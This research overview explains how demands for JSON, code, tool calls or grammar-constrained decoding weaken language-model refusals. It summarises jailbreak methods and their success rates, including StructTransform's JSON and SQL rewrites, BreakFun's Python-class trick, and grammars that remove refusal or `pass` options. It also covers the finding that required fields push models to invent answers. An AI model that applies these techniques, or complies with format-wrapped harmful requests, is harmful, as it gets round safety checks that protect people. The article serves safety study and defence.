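# Output format requirements as a jailbreak route and a monitoring signal

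## Output formats, enforced formats and refusals

A format requirement is a demand that a language model's answer take a particular form, such as JSON (a plain-text notation that stores data in named fields), program code, a table, a template or a call to an outside tool. Developers impose these requirements because ordinary software cannot reliably read free prose. The requirements matter for AI safety because companies train models to refuse harmful requests using examples that mostly show refusals in plain sentences. A model that refuses a request in conversation may comply when the same request comes with a demand for JSON or code. Researchers study this as a way to attack models. They also study whether formatted answers, and a model's internal state while it writes them, can help a monitor tell refusal from compliance.

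### How models write, and how they learn to refuse

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program around the model, the decoder, draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the notation of Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, a model $M$ that has received a prompt $p$ draws its token number $t$ as

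$$y_t \sim P_M(\cdot \mid p, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything written so far. Nothing here guarantees a particular form. A misplaced comma keeps some small probability at every step, and one misplaced comma is enough to make a JSON file unreadable.

A refusal is a response that declines a request. It may be a prose sentence, an entry in a separate field of the system's reply, or an action that the model withholds. Developers teach refusals after the main training run, by having the model imitate sample answers, by training it to prefer one answer in a pair, or by reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual aim as making the probability that a malicious prompt gets an answer from the set of refusal responses close to one. In the paired method, the preferred answer is typically a prose refusal such as "I cannot assist with that", and the other is a harmful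 completion.

Refusal training can closely follow the conventions of prose. The instructions for preparing training data in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) require every answer to a harmful request to open with a short refusal statement, followed by at least two sentences of explanation. Refusals in use vary more. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) separates direct refusals from indirect ones, which offer an alternative without answering the question. Both kinds are still written in sentences, and it is hard to see how either could be expressed in a record with three numeric fields.

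### Three kinds of format requirement

A weather report can illustrate all three kinds. The simplest is a requested format, where a user asks about the weather in Paris and adds that the answer should be a JSON object with a location and a temperature. The instruction is only text in the prompt, so the model can follow it, follow it badly or answer in prose. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the older model gpt-4-0613 scored under 40% on a test of complex formats. Training a newer model for the task brought the score to 93%, which the company still considered too unreliable for developers to build on.

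To enforce a format, the developer submits a schema, a machine-readable description of the permitted fields, and the decoder blocks every token that would break it. One of OpenAI's sample schemas, for weather data, requires a location as text, a unit that must be F, C or null, and a value between −130 and 130. Under that schema the model can return `{"location": "Paris", "unit": "C", "value": 25}`, but it cannot write an introductory sentence first. OpenAI also still offers an older setting, JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON without prescribing the fields.

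The third kind is the tool call, a structured output that names a function and supplies its arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a developer describes a function called get_weather, a user asks about San Francisco, and the model returns the function's name with the location "San Francisco, CA". According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the developer's application then runs the function and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its reply or make further calls. An application may execute a harmful call immediately, whereas a person has to read a harmful text and act on it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that refusals in text do not reliably carry over to harmful tool calls.

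Tool calls overlap with the other two kinds because a developer can enforce them or leave them unenforced. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. A developer can instead require it to call some tool, or one named function. A separate "strict" setting forces the arguments to match the schema, which the model otherwise tries to follow without any guarantee. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes combining the two controls, so that the model must call a tool and the arguments must match the schema. Under the default setting, Claude often writes a few words to the user before making a call, which leaves room for a refusal in prose. An experiment on "tool calling" can therefore mean different things depending on these settings.

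### Constrained decoding, step by step

Enforced formats rely on constrained decoding, which starts from a grammar, the set of rules that defines which outputs are valid. A JSON schema is one way to state such rules. OpenAI converts each schema it receives into a context-free grammar, which can describe structures nested to any depth. Simpler pattern-matching methods handle deep nesting poorly, for instance when closing the right number of brackets.

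Before each new token, the decoder has to recompute which tokens the grammar permits next, because the permitted set changes as the text grows. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), once the model has written an opening brace, only a quotation mark (to start a field name) or a closing brace (to leave the object empty) may follow. Formally, a token belongs to the permitted set $A_t$ at step $t$ if at least one continuation after it would complete an output that the grammar accepts.

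The decoder then applies a mask. It sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly zero, and it rescales the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to one. If $\pi_t(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$ at step $t$, the rescaled probability $q_t(v)$ is

$$q_t(v) = \frac{\pi_t(v)}{\sum_{w \in A_t} \pi_t(w)} \quad \text{for every } v \text{ in } A_t.$$

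Suppose the model has reached the temperature field and assigns 60% probability to a quotation mark (which would begin a word such as "mild"), 30% to the number 21 and 10% to the number 20. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes the quotation mark, and the remaining probabilities rescale to 75% for 21 and 25% for 20. The decoder draws a token, updates its position in the grammar and repeats until the output is complete, without changing the model's parameters.

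*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows formally that masking step by step does not reproduce the mix of valid outputs the model would write without it. Suppose two opening tokens are permitted, A with probability 60% and B with 40%, and the model would go on to finish validly only one time in ten after A but always after B. If the model wrote freely and the invalid outputs were discarded, about 87% of the rest would begin with B. The masked decoder still picks B only 40% of the time, because the mask checks whether a valid ending exists and ignores how likely the model is to reach it. When the decoder picks A, it forces the model down a path that it would rarely have completed validly. An enforced answer is therefore weaker evidence of the model's own tendencies than it may look.

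Grammars also differ in how much freedom they leave the model. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures this freedom by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step and adding up the results. A fixed string scores zero, and an unrestricted text field approaches the maximum, roughly 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. Unlike a schema with a free-text field, one made up of numbers and fixed choices leaves practically no room for a prose refusal, so a grammar can exclude such refusals even if its rules never mention safety.

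The guarantee covers only the output's form. Google's *Structured outputs* advises developers to have their application check the values even when the syntax is correct. Commercial services also depart from the textbook procedure. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the grammar constrains Claude's direct output but not its preliminary thinking, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and an answer cut off at the length limit may be invalid. A result from an open model with a bare decoder may not hold for a service with these exceptions.

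### Why developers use it, and where

Developers mostly enforce output formats for ordinary reasons. A booking system that expects the number 2 as its passenger count may crash if the model returns "two", or the digit in quotation marks. Without enforcement, developers have to check each answer and retry the bad ones. OpenAI reported a score of 100% with enforcement on a test where training alone had reached 93%.

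The main technical drawback of enforcing a format is slower output, but the slowdown is shrinking. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) presents a method that computes masks faster than earlier methods, by up to 700 times for complex programming languages and up to 30 times for JSON schemas. Its overall output speed is close to that of unconstrained decoding.

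In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer schema enforcement through their programming interfaces (APIs), but they give developers different amounts of control. Each supports a subset of the JSON Schema language, and Anthropic's excludes schemas that refer to themselves. OpenAI also lets developers write their own grammar for the text that a model passes to a custom tool. Zhang and colleagues also list Fireworks AI, which hosts other developers' models, among the services that accept grammars. People who run open models themselves have the widest choice. According to its *Structured Outputs* page, the serving program vLLM can restrict an answer to a list of options, a text pattern, a JSON schema or a full grammar. Its competitor SGLang also has constrained decoding built in.

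### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a transformation of a harmful prompt or a change to the system's configuration, which includes the decoding scheme. This definition covers both requested formats, which alter the prompt, and enforced formats, which alter the configuration. The phrase "harmful request plus JSON" could describe either attack.

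Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model produced harmful content. With $n$ requests $P_i$ and responses $R_i$,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i),$$

where the safety judge $J$ returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to label unsafe text, and had three people check a subset of its labels. The threshold matters as much as the judge. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the code implements any malicious requirement even partially, and a stricter rule would give lower figures for the same outputs.

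Format requirements make refusals harder to detect. *SafeSteer* (2026) detects them with a list of stock phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and with a model judge whose written definition of refusal also covers responses that lecture the user and give no usable answer. A phrase list works tolerably well on chat replies, but on structured data it would miss refusals such as an empty JSON object, and it would count a harmful answer as a refusal if one of its fields contained the word "illegal". A model judge can avoid these errors if someone has checked it on structured outputs.

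Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that many comparisons between published rates are unsound, because two rates are comparable only if both are valid estimates of the same quantity. A study that samples one answer per request measures something different from a study that samples many and keeps the most harmful. The most informative figures on formats therefore come from single studies in which the same model answers the same requests with and without the format. Even then, a judge that makes more mistakes on JSON than on prose could create part of the difference.

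### Who supplies the format

The problem a schema poses depends on where it comes from. Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who chooses both the prompt and the grammar, as anyone running an open model at home can, and as customers can with an API that accepts grammars. The attacker can inspect a failed attempt, tighten the rules and try again. Zhang and colleagues' attack works with the standard grammar of an ordinary programming language, so the grammar need not look suspicious.

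More often, an honest developer sets the schema and other people supply the input. A malicious user can then change the request but not the schema, so the risk comes from cases the developer didn't plan for. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent content as a result. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases.

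Software between the developer and the model can add its own format requirements. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic automatically inserts a system prompt that explains the expected format. OpenAI places function definitions in the system message and, in its newer Responses API, tries to convert a tool's schema to strict mode if the developer has left that setting out. A developer may therefore get an enforced format without asking for one. The inserted text also complicates research. A test of enforcement through such a service also tests a format request in the prompt, so either could cause a change in refusals. Experimenters can separate the two with vLLM, where describing the schema in the prompt is recommended but not required.

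## Why a required format can displace a refusal

A demand for JSON, code or a tool call can make a model answer a request that it would refuse in prose, and there are four main explanations for this. The demand may put two training goals in conflict, or it may create a situation that the model's safety training didn't cover. It may make the response start without the opening words on which refusals depend. If a decoder enforces the format, the grammar may not allow any refusal. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they imply different predictions and remedies.

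### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how companies train models. One, which they called competing objectives, is that companies train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can force a choice among these goals. A request for JSON is harmless in itself, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model follows the formatting instruction, its usual apology no longer fits the format, and a harmful answer becomes more likely. An instruction about writing style can have the same effect, since a model that has agreed to avoid long words is unlikely to continue with a professionally worded refusal.

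The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because the main training uses far more varied text than safety training does, so the model acquires skills that safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow requests written in Base64, but its safety training probably included no examples of refusing them. The researchers also list unusual output formats such as JSON among the skills that safety training may have missed.

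JSON thus appears in *Jailbroken* under both headings. The paper tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models, on 32 harmful requests. Without any attack, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude none. When the prompt asked for JSON made up of very short strings, GPT-4 gave 11 and Claude three. This result alone fits either explanation. GPT-4 also gave eight harmful answers under rules that excluded common refusal phrases and none under inverted rules that encouraged an apology, which supports competing objectives. When the request was in plain English but the answer had to be in Base64, it gave only two. An unfamiliar output format did little by itself in that case, although 32 requests are too few to be conclusive.

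Wei and colleagues did not expect either weakness to disappear as models grow. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, and larger models acquire more skills that safety training can miss. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand Base64 requests, which protected it from the attack. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesizes that a model which resists several attacks separately may fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in the safety data. Of the individual attacks Wei and colleagues tested on GPT-4, the most successful combined formatting constraints with other techniques and produced 30 harmful answers out of 32.

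Evidence suggests that common formats can be more dangerous than rare ones, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole problem. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven safety benchmarks and removed the words that specified a style, such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the style wording than without it. Removing the wording can leave a bare noun phrase that is hardly a request, but the effect also appeared in a controlled experiment with synthetic styles.

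In the OLMo models, the styles that raised the attack success rate were more common in the ordinary instruction data. Xiao and colleagues then trained a Llama model on harmless requests for lists or poems, and it became more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style. A model may therefore learn to treat a familiar style as a sign that a request is benign. JSON could be risky for the same reason, since developers train models to produce it. The mismatch would then be that helpfulness training covers the format but safety training does not.

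*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that eight models with downloadable parameters failed to recognise harm when tools were available. Information about a request's harmfulness was still easy to extract from the models' internal activations, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful than without tools before the models refused it. This suggests that the models' ability to recognise harm carries over to the tool setting better than their tendency to refuse once they recognise it.

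### Safety training that acts on the opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When the researchers made the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin an answer.

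To see whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers ran the trained and base versions over the same harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at each position $k$. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}.$$

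Here $x$ is the request, $h_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. In the extreme case, training would reduce the probability of the first harmful token $h_1$ to zero and leave the rest untouched:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0.$$

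In the extreme case, a model would never start a harmful answer itself but would always complete one if someone else supplied the first token. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a weaker form of this behavior. It produced harmful content 42% of the time after researchers supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time after they supplied forty.

An enforced format also fixes the opening tokens of a response. A JSON object has to start with a brace, so it cannot start with "I cannot". But the content of the opening matters too. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave seven harmful answers when instructed to begin with cheerful agreement and two when instructed to begin with "Hello!". A brace seems closer to "Hello!" because it does not promise help, though field names fixed by the schema might push the model further towards an answer.

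*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety training concentrates on the opening of a response. When a model is trained to imitate a sample refusal, the correction to each token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives that token. The base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, so the correction there is large. After "I cannot", much of what follows is already likely, so the corrections are smaller. The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but their measured probabilities were closer to 0.5, so real training should be less concentrated on openings than the theorem implies. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the concentration to the influence of early tokens on all later predictions, which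 means that the parameters behind those tokens receive corrections from many positions.

Whether newer models refuse still depends on how their responses begin. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, got harmful answers from every model they tested by supplying the opening words of the response, often for more than 95% of requests. This figure favors the attacker because it counts a request as a success if any of 115 attempts worked. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were more resistant.

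Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of the answer fell from 42% to 3%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged training almost tripled the suppression of harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found changes throughout their answers to harmful requests.

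Even so, depth may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues were able to redirect a model by inserting a short harmful passage after a long stretch of refusal. A record with several fields might offer similar opportunities for redirection, because the model starts afresh in each field, but that is conjecture. The model may well recognise the harm as it continues, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

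### What an enforced grammar rules out

For enforced formats, a simpler argument needs no theory of training. Let $R$ be the set of refusals that a model has learned and $L(G)$ the set of outputs that a grammar $G$ accepts. Constrained decoding gives zero probability to everything outside $L(G)$. If the two sets have no member in common, it follows, as Zhang and colleagues point out, that

$$R \cap L(G) = \emptyset \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr_{y \sim P_M^G(\cdot \mid p)}[\,y \in R\,] = 0,$$

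where $P_M^G$ is the distribution of model $M$'s outputs under the grammar.

Suppose a model is about to answer a request for malicious code. It gives probability 0.97 to a token that opens a refusal, and 0.02 and 0.01 to two tokens that open a program. The grammar accepts only the code tokens, so the decoder removes the refusal token and divides the other two probabilities by their sum:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.01} \approx 0.67, \qquad \frac{0.01}{0.02+0.01} \approx 0.33.$$

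With the grammar applied, a model that was 97% likely to start refusing is certain to start a program instead. In practice, the grammar may block the refusal one token later. Python accepts "I" as a variable name, so a Python grammar could allow "I" and then block "cannot".

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the sum in the denominator the feasible mass, $\alpha$. They measure the distortion at each step as $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is the KL divergence of the masked probabilities from the original ones. Here $\alpha$ is 0.03 and the distortion is about 3.5, using natural logarithms. If the model had leaned more strongly towards refusing, with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.0002 and 0.0001, masking would still have produced 0.67 and 0.33, and only the distortion would have changed, to about 8.1. The code itself therefore need not reveal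 how strongly the model leaned towards refusing.

### Declining inside the format

The 0.67 and 0.33 describe which code token comes next, and either token could open a harmless program. The formal argument excludes the refusals in $R$ and leaves open what replaces them. If $H$ is the set of harmful outputs, then

$$\Pr[y \in H] = 1 - \Pr[y \in L(G) \setminus H].$$

A harmful answer is certain only if the model assigns zero probability to every harmless output the grammar accepts. Ordinary programming languages accept many harmless programs. A JSON schema may allow a null value or an empty field, and a free-text field can hold a refusal. A model with tools can decline by not calling one, unless the developer requires a call. Even if a schema has only number fields, a meaningless number may do no harm.

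Models sometimes decline by choosing a harmless output that the format allows. Under a Python grammar, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often answered malicious requests with `pass`, a statement that does nothing. Removing `pass` from the grammar increased attack success. An attacker who controls the grammar can therefore remove the harmless options that a model tends to use, and an honest developer can add some.

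Because masking distorts the mix of valid outputs, it can also change how often a model picks a harmless option. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one of 17 equally likely valid strings comes up half the time under masking. Masking would make the model look much more dangerous than it is if that string stood for the only harmful program, and much safer if it stood for the only harmless one.

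### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A controlled experiment would keep the model and the harmful request fixed and change one condition at a time. The explanations predict different patterns of refusal in such an experiment, including refusals written in the required format.

| Explanation | Refusals should return when | Refusals should stay rare when |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | the prompt makes the format optional | the prompt insists on the format, however familiar it is |
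| Mismatched generalisation | safety training includes refusals in that format | training adds only prose refusals |
| Shallow safety training | the model can write prose first, or has learned to recover from a bad opening | the opening is fixed, even if the model can write freely afterwards |
| Exclusion by the grammar | the developer stops enforcing the format, or adds a field for refusals | the grammar accepts no refusal, whatever the prompt |

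Some existing results already favour certain explanations over others. Exclusion by the grammar cannot explain Wei and colleagues' JSON results, because their prompts only requested the format and the models could still answer in prose. Rodríguez and colleagues showed models a set of tools but told them to reply in conversation. Refusals fell in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points in the version without an instruction to call a tool. Nothing blocked a prose refusal or fixed the opening words, so mismatched generalisation fits this result best.

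A strict version of mismatched generalisation, in which prose training has no effect on other output forms, does not fit the evidence either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that training on plain-text refusals also reduced unsafe tool calls in models that kept using tools for harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues also got some benefit under a code grammar from training on prose refusals, although training on harmless code worked far better. Their benefit is hard to interpret because the training pairs also marked harmful code as the worse answer, which could have made harmful code less likely without teaching the model any new way to decline.

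A weakened refusal signal also seems to be only part of the cause of unsafe tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports that restoring the signal inside the model reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of five models. When restoring it did work, the model mostly dropped the call instead of making a safe one.

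## Experiments in which the prompt asks for a format

Few experiments with requested formats keep the harmful request word for word and change only the format of the answer. The phrase "create a list of" sets a task as well as a format, and rewriting a request as a database query also makes its purpose harder to see. An increase in harmful answers can therefore come from the format, a clearer task or a disguised purpose.

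### Harmful requests with and without style words

The broadest evidence comes from a comparison by Xiao and colleagues, who removed the style words from 2,134 harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reduced each request to its core intent using only words from the original, and the researchers dropped the 4% of requests in which it found nothing to remove. A second model checked that each short version followed from the original, and the researchers inspected 100 examples by hand.

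A paired t-test on the attack success rates with and without the style words gave a p-value of 0.0002, so the increase in 32 of the 36 models is unlikely to be due to chance. Mistral's models showed the largest increases, followed by the DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and GPT families, though GPT-4o mini was the only GPT model tested. Gemma and Llama models showed smaller increases or even decreases. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted the effect. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and two dedicated safety classifiers produced closely matching trends.

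The researchers looked for a cause in the models' attention weights, which control how strongly each token of the input influences the processing of the others. For each of the 35 open models, they subtracted the average weight on the intent words from the average weight on the style words. Models with a larger difference tended to show a larger increase in attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (identical rankings would give 1). But both measures also varied by model family, with Mistral's models generally high on both and Gemma's low. Another difference between the families, such as the amount of safety training, could produce the same correlation.

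The trimming probably removed more than style. In one of the published examples, a question about how to kill a person becomes the command "Kill a person", which a chatbot cannot carry out. Another request no longer asks for a script that exploits software flaws, and a third no longer asks for detailed instructions. A model that receives the short version has less to comply with, and a judge may score its vaguer answer as safe. Some of the difference in results is probably because the original version states the task more clearly.

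A smaller experiment by Xiao and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, adding one of six styles to each of 50 bare intents. On average across the 36 models, asking for a list raised the attack success rate by 1.5 percentage points and asking for a code function raised it by 3.5. The increase was 5.1 points for a legal document, 10.2 for a poem, 13.4 for a news story and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. The two styles closest to what software developers ask for had the smallest effects. With 50 requests, 1.5 points is less than one extra harmful answer per model. Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of style, since "write a news story" also adds a task to a bare phrase.

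Rewording alone can change individual answers without changing the average. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in five versions each, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Only six of 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant change in unsafe answers, and most of those were decreases. Yet between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Repeating the original wording five times produced no such changes in the two models the researchers checked. They did not vary the output format, but a small average change, like the one for lists, could also hide requests that flip in both directions. Such flips do not explain why 32 of Xiao and colleagues'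 36 models changed in the same direction.

### Requests rewritten as JSON or SQL

Much larger effects appear when an attacker rewrites the whole request as structured data. In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) had the language model DeepSeek V3 rewrite 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One version described the wanted information as a JSON schema, and another as a query in SQL, a language for requesting records from a database. The target model then had to supply matching data. The attack success rates were as follows.

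| Model | Plain request | JSON | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6% | 83.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 7.5% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 62.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 17.0% | 88.7% |

The comparison favours the rewritten requests, because the researchers tried each one up to ten times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, but tried the plain request only once. Retries cannot explain the whole difference, though, because successful attacks needed only about two to four attempts on average. In a separate benchmark with one attempt per attack, eight structured attacks succeeded 48% of the time on average, although some of them also used other disguises.

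Claude refused 81% of the JSON prompts but only 8% of the SQL ones. Yoosuf and colleagues suspect that Claude had learned to refuse JSON attacks because public collections of adversarial prompts contain them, and that this training did not carry over to SQL. Their tests of other languages on Claude complicate this explanation. Attack success rates were between 13% and 28% for three more data formats, YAML, XML and Protocol Buffers, but 82% for Cypher, a query language for graph databases. Perhaps Claude is more vulnerable to query languages than to data formats because a query is already an instruction to return results.

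Unfamiliarity does not predict the ranking either. The researchers had language models invent two notations and explained them to the target model in the prompt. No safety training could have covered these notations, yet attacks using them succeeded on Claude only 9% and 23% of the time, far less often than attacks using SQL, a very common language. On the 90B Llama model, they succeeded 71% and 86% of the time. If refusals weakened as the format became rarer, as a simple version of mismatched generalisation predicts, the invented notations would have worked best on both models.

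Yoosuf and colleagues compared structure with other disguises by testing the 90B Llama model with two tricks that leave the request in ordinary sentences. Role-play, in which the model pretends to be a web server, succeeded 17.5% of the time. Encoding the text as numbers succeeded 5.4% of the time, and the two together succeeded 36% of the time. JSON alone had reached 78.6%, more than double the rate of the two tricks combined, and JSON with both tricks reached 94.3%.

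But rewriting the request as JSON also disguises it, because the parts of a sentence are scattered over nested fields and the verb may end up far from its object. Separating this effect from that of the required output format would require testing both a plain request that demands a JSON answer and a JSON-encoded request that allows a prose answer. *StructTransform* reports neither test. The early JSON test by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt comes closest to the first, since it left the request in plain English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a third of the requests in that test, which suggests that the output format has a real effect, but a smaller one than the GPT-4o figures in the table would imply.

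All the models in the table date from 2024. OpenAI's o1, the one early reasoning model in the study, gave harmful answers to 78% of the requests after up to four structured attacks on each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 90B Llama model reached 100% after eight, so their totals are not directly comparable with o1's.

### Asking what a program would print

The BreakFun attack leaves the harmful request in the prompt as ordinary text, whereas *StructTransform* rewrites it. In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) showed models a short Python program that defines a class, which is a template for a record with named fields, and asked what the program would print if run. To answer, the model has to make up contents for the fields.

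The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average across 13 models. The rate was about 98% for seven models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 78% for six that they reached through APIs, where the provider may add its own filters. Among the API models, it ranged from 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Kimi-K2. To count as a success, an answer had to contain specific, usable steps. An answer that filled the fields with a harmless substitute, such as baking a cake, counted as a refusal. Three human experts classified all the responses.

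Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas then removed or replaced one component at a time in three of the models: Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 12B. The complete prompt succeeded 94% of the time. The average fell to:

- 86% without the introduction that presents the question as a beginner's
- 72% without the instructions to reason step by step
- 66% when neutral labels such as "field_1" replaced the suggestive field names
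- 35% without the class definition.

The bare structure accounts for roughly the rise from 35% to 66%, and the names for roughly the rise from 66% to 94%. With neutral names, the models often still completed the exercise but filled the fields with harmless content. The structure seems to get a model to answer, and the names seem to steer what it writes. A single generic class with ordinary names, used for all ten categories of harm, still reached 74%, so an attacker does not need to tailor the fields to each request.

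Because the request stays readable, these results come closer than *StructTransform*'s to measuring the effect of the required output. They do not isolate that effect, since deleting the class definition also deletes most of what makes the prompt look like a programming exercise. A second experiment shows that the surrounding code partly obscures the request even when nothing is encoded. The researchers gave the whole prompt to three small models and asked only whether it was harmful. Gemma 3 12B flagged 70% of the prompts, Qwen3 8B 62% and Ministral 8B 50%. When the models first had to copy every sentence and text string out of the code and then assess each one, the rates rose to 100%, 87% and 91%, respectively. Without the copying step, the same procedure gave 77%, 64% and 61%.

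So the judges could recognise the harm but often missed it inside the code. A model answering the prompt may miss it for the same reason, though judging and answering are different tasks. The copying step caused false alarms on 3% to 12% of borderline but harmless requests. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas did not test it on harmless prompts with large schemas, where false alarms seem most likely. They also limit their explanation to simulated programs, excluding JSON and SQL because neither involves creating an object while a program runs.

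### Multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions better isolate the effect of the format, because a researcher can change the options without changing the rest of the prompt. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, translated them into English and gave each question four harmful answer options. They tested 14 models with increasingly insistent prompts, from the open question to an instruction to pick an option and explain the choice. On average, the share of responses with concrete harmful reasoning or steps rose from about 5% in both languages to 53.4% in Chinese and 51.7% in English.

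On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 1.0% for the open question and 31.0% when it had to choose an option and explain its choice. Dropping the explanation made almost no difference (30.0%). Dropping the four options but still insisting on an answer with an explanation lowered the rate to 8.7%. The insistence on an answer therefore accounts for perhaps eight percentage points of the increase, and most of the rest depends on the harmful options, which give the model something specific to endorse. In a test on four models, the researchers kept the harmful question and replaced the options with harmless ones. The share of responses with concrete harmful content fell from between 27% and 71% to at most 2%, although the models still complied with the multiple-choice task.

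Adding a fifth option, "I refuse to answer", had a large effect on most of the models tested. On the English questions, GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.3% to 1.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 96.7% to 6.7%. Both models could already have refused in prose, so they apparently detected the harm but tended to keep to the format, as competing objectives would predict. Llama 3.1 8B chose the refusal option only 2% of the time, and its rate hardly changed, going from 70.0% to 64.7%.

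Two of the newer models had rates near zero on the questions that people wrote. GPT-5 never exceeded 4.3% in either language under any prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 5.7%. Recency alone does not explain this, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 43.3% in Chinese. When GPT-5 wrote the Chinese questions, its own rate rose to 82.7% and Claude's to 99.7%. These high rates are hard to compare with the low ones because GPT-5's questions may be subtler or closer to the border of what counts as harmful, and the researchers did not measure how many of the answers contained concrete harmful steps.

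### Formats that change behaviour without a jailbreak

Models also tend to fill in a required format when the request is harmless. *PhantomFill* (2026) used questions for which the honest answer was that no evidence existed, and varied only the output format. When asked to fill in JSON fields, all nine open models invented answers 60% to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet did so 90% of the time. Adding a "no evidence" value to the schema helped mainly the models that needed it least, much as the refusal option did little for Llama. These rates measure failures of honesty rather than compliance with harmful requests, but they do show that a required field can suppress other ways of declining besides safety refusals.

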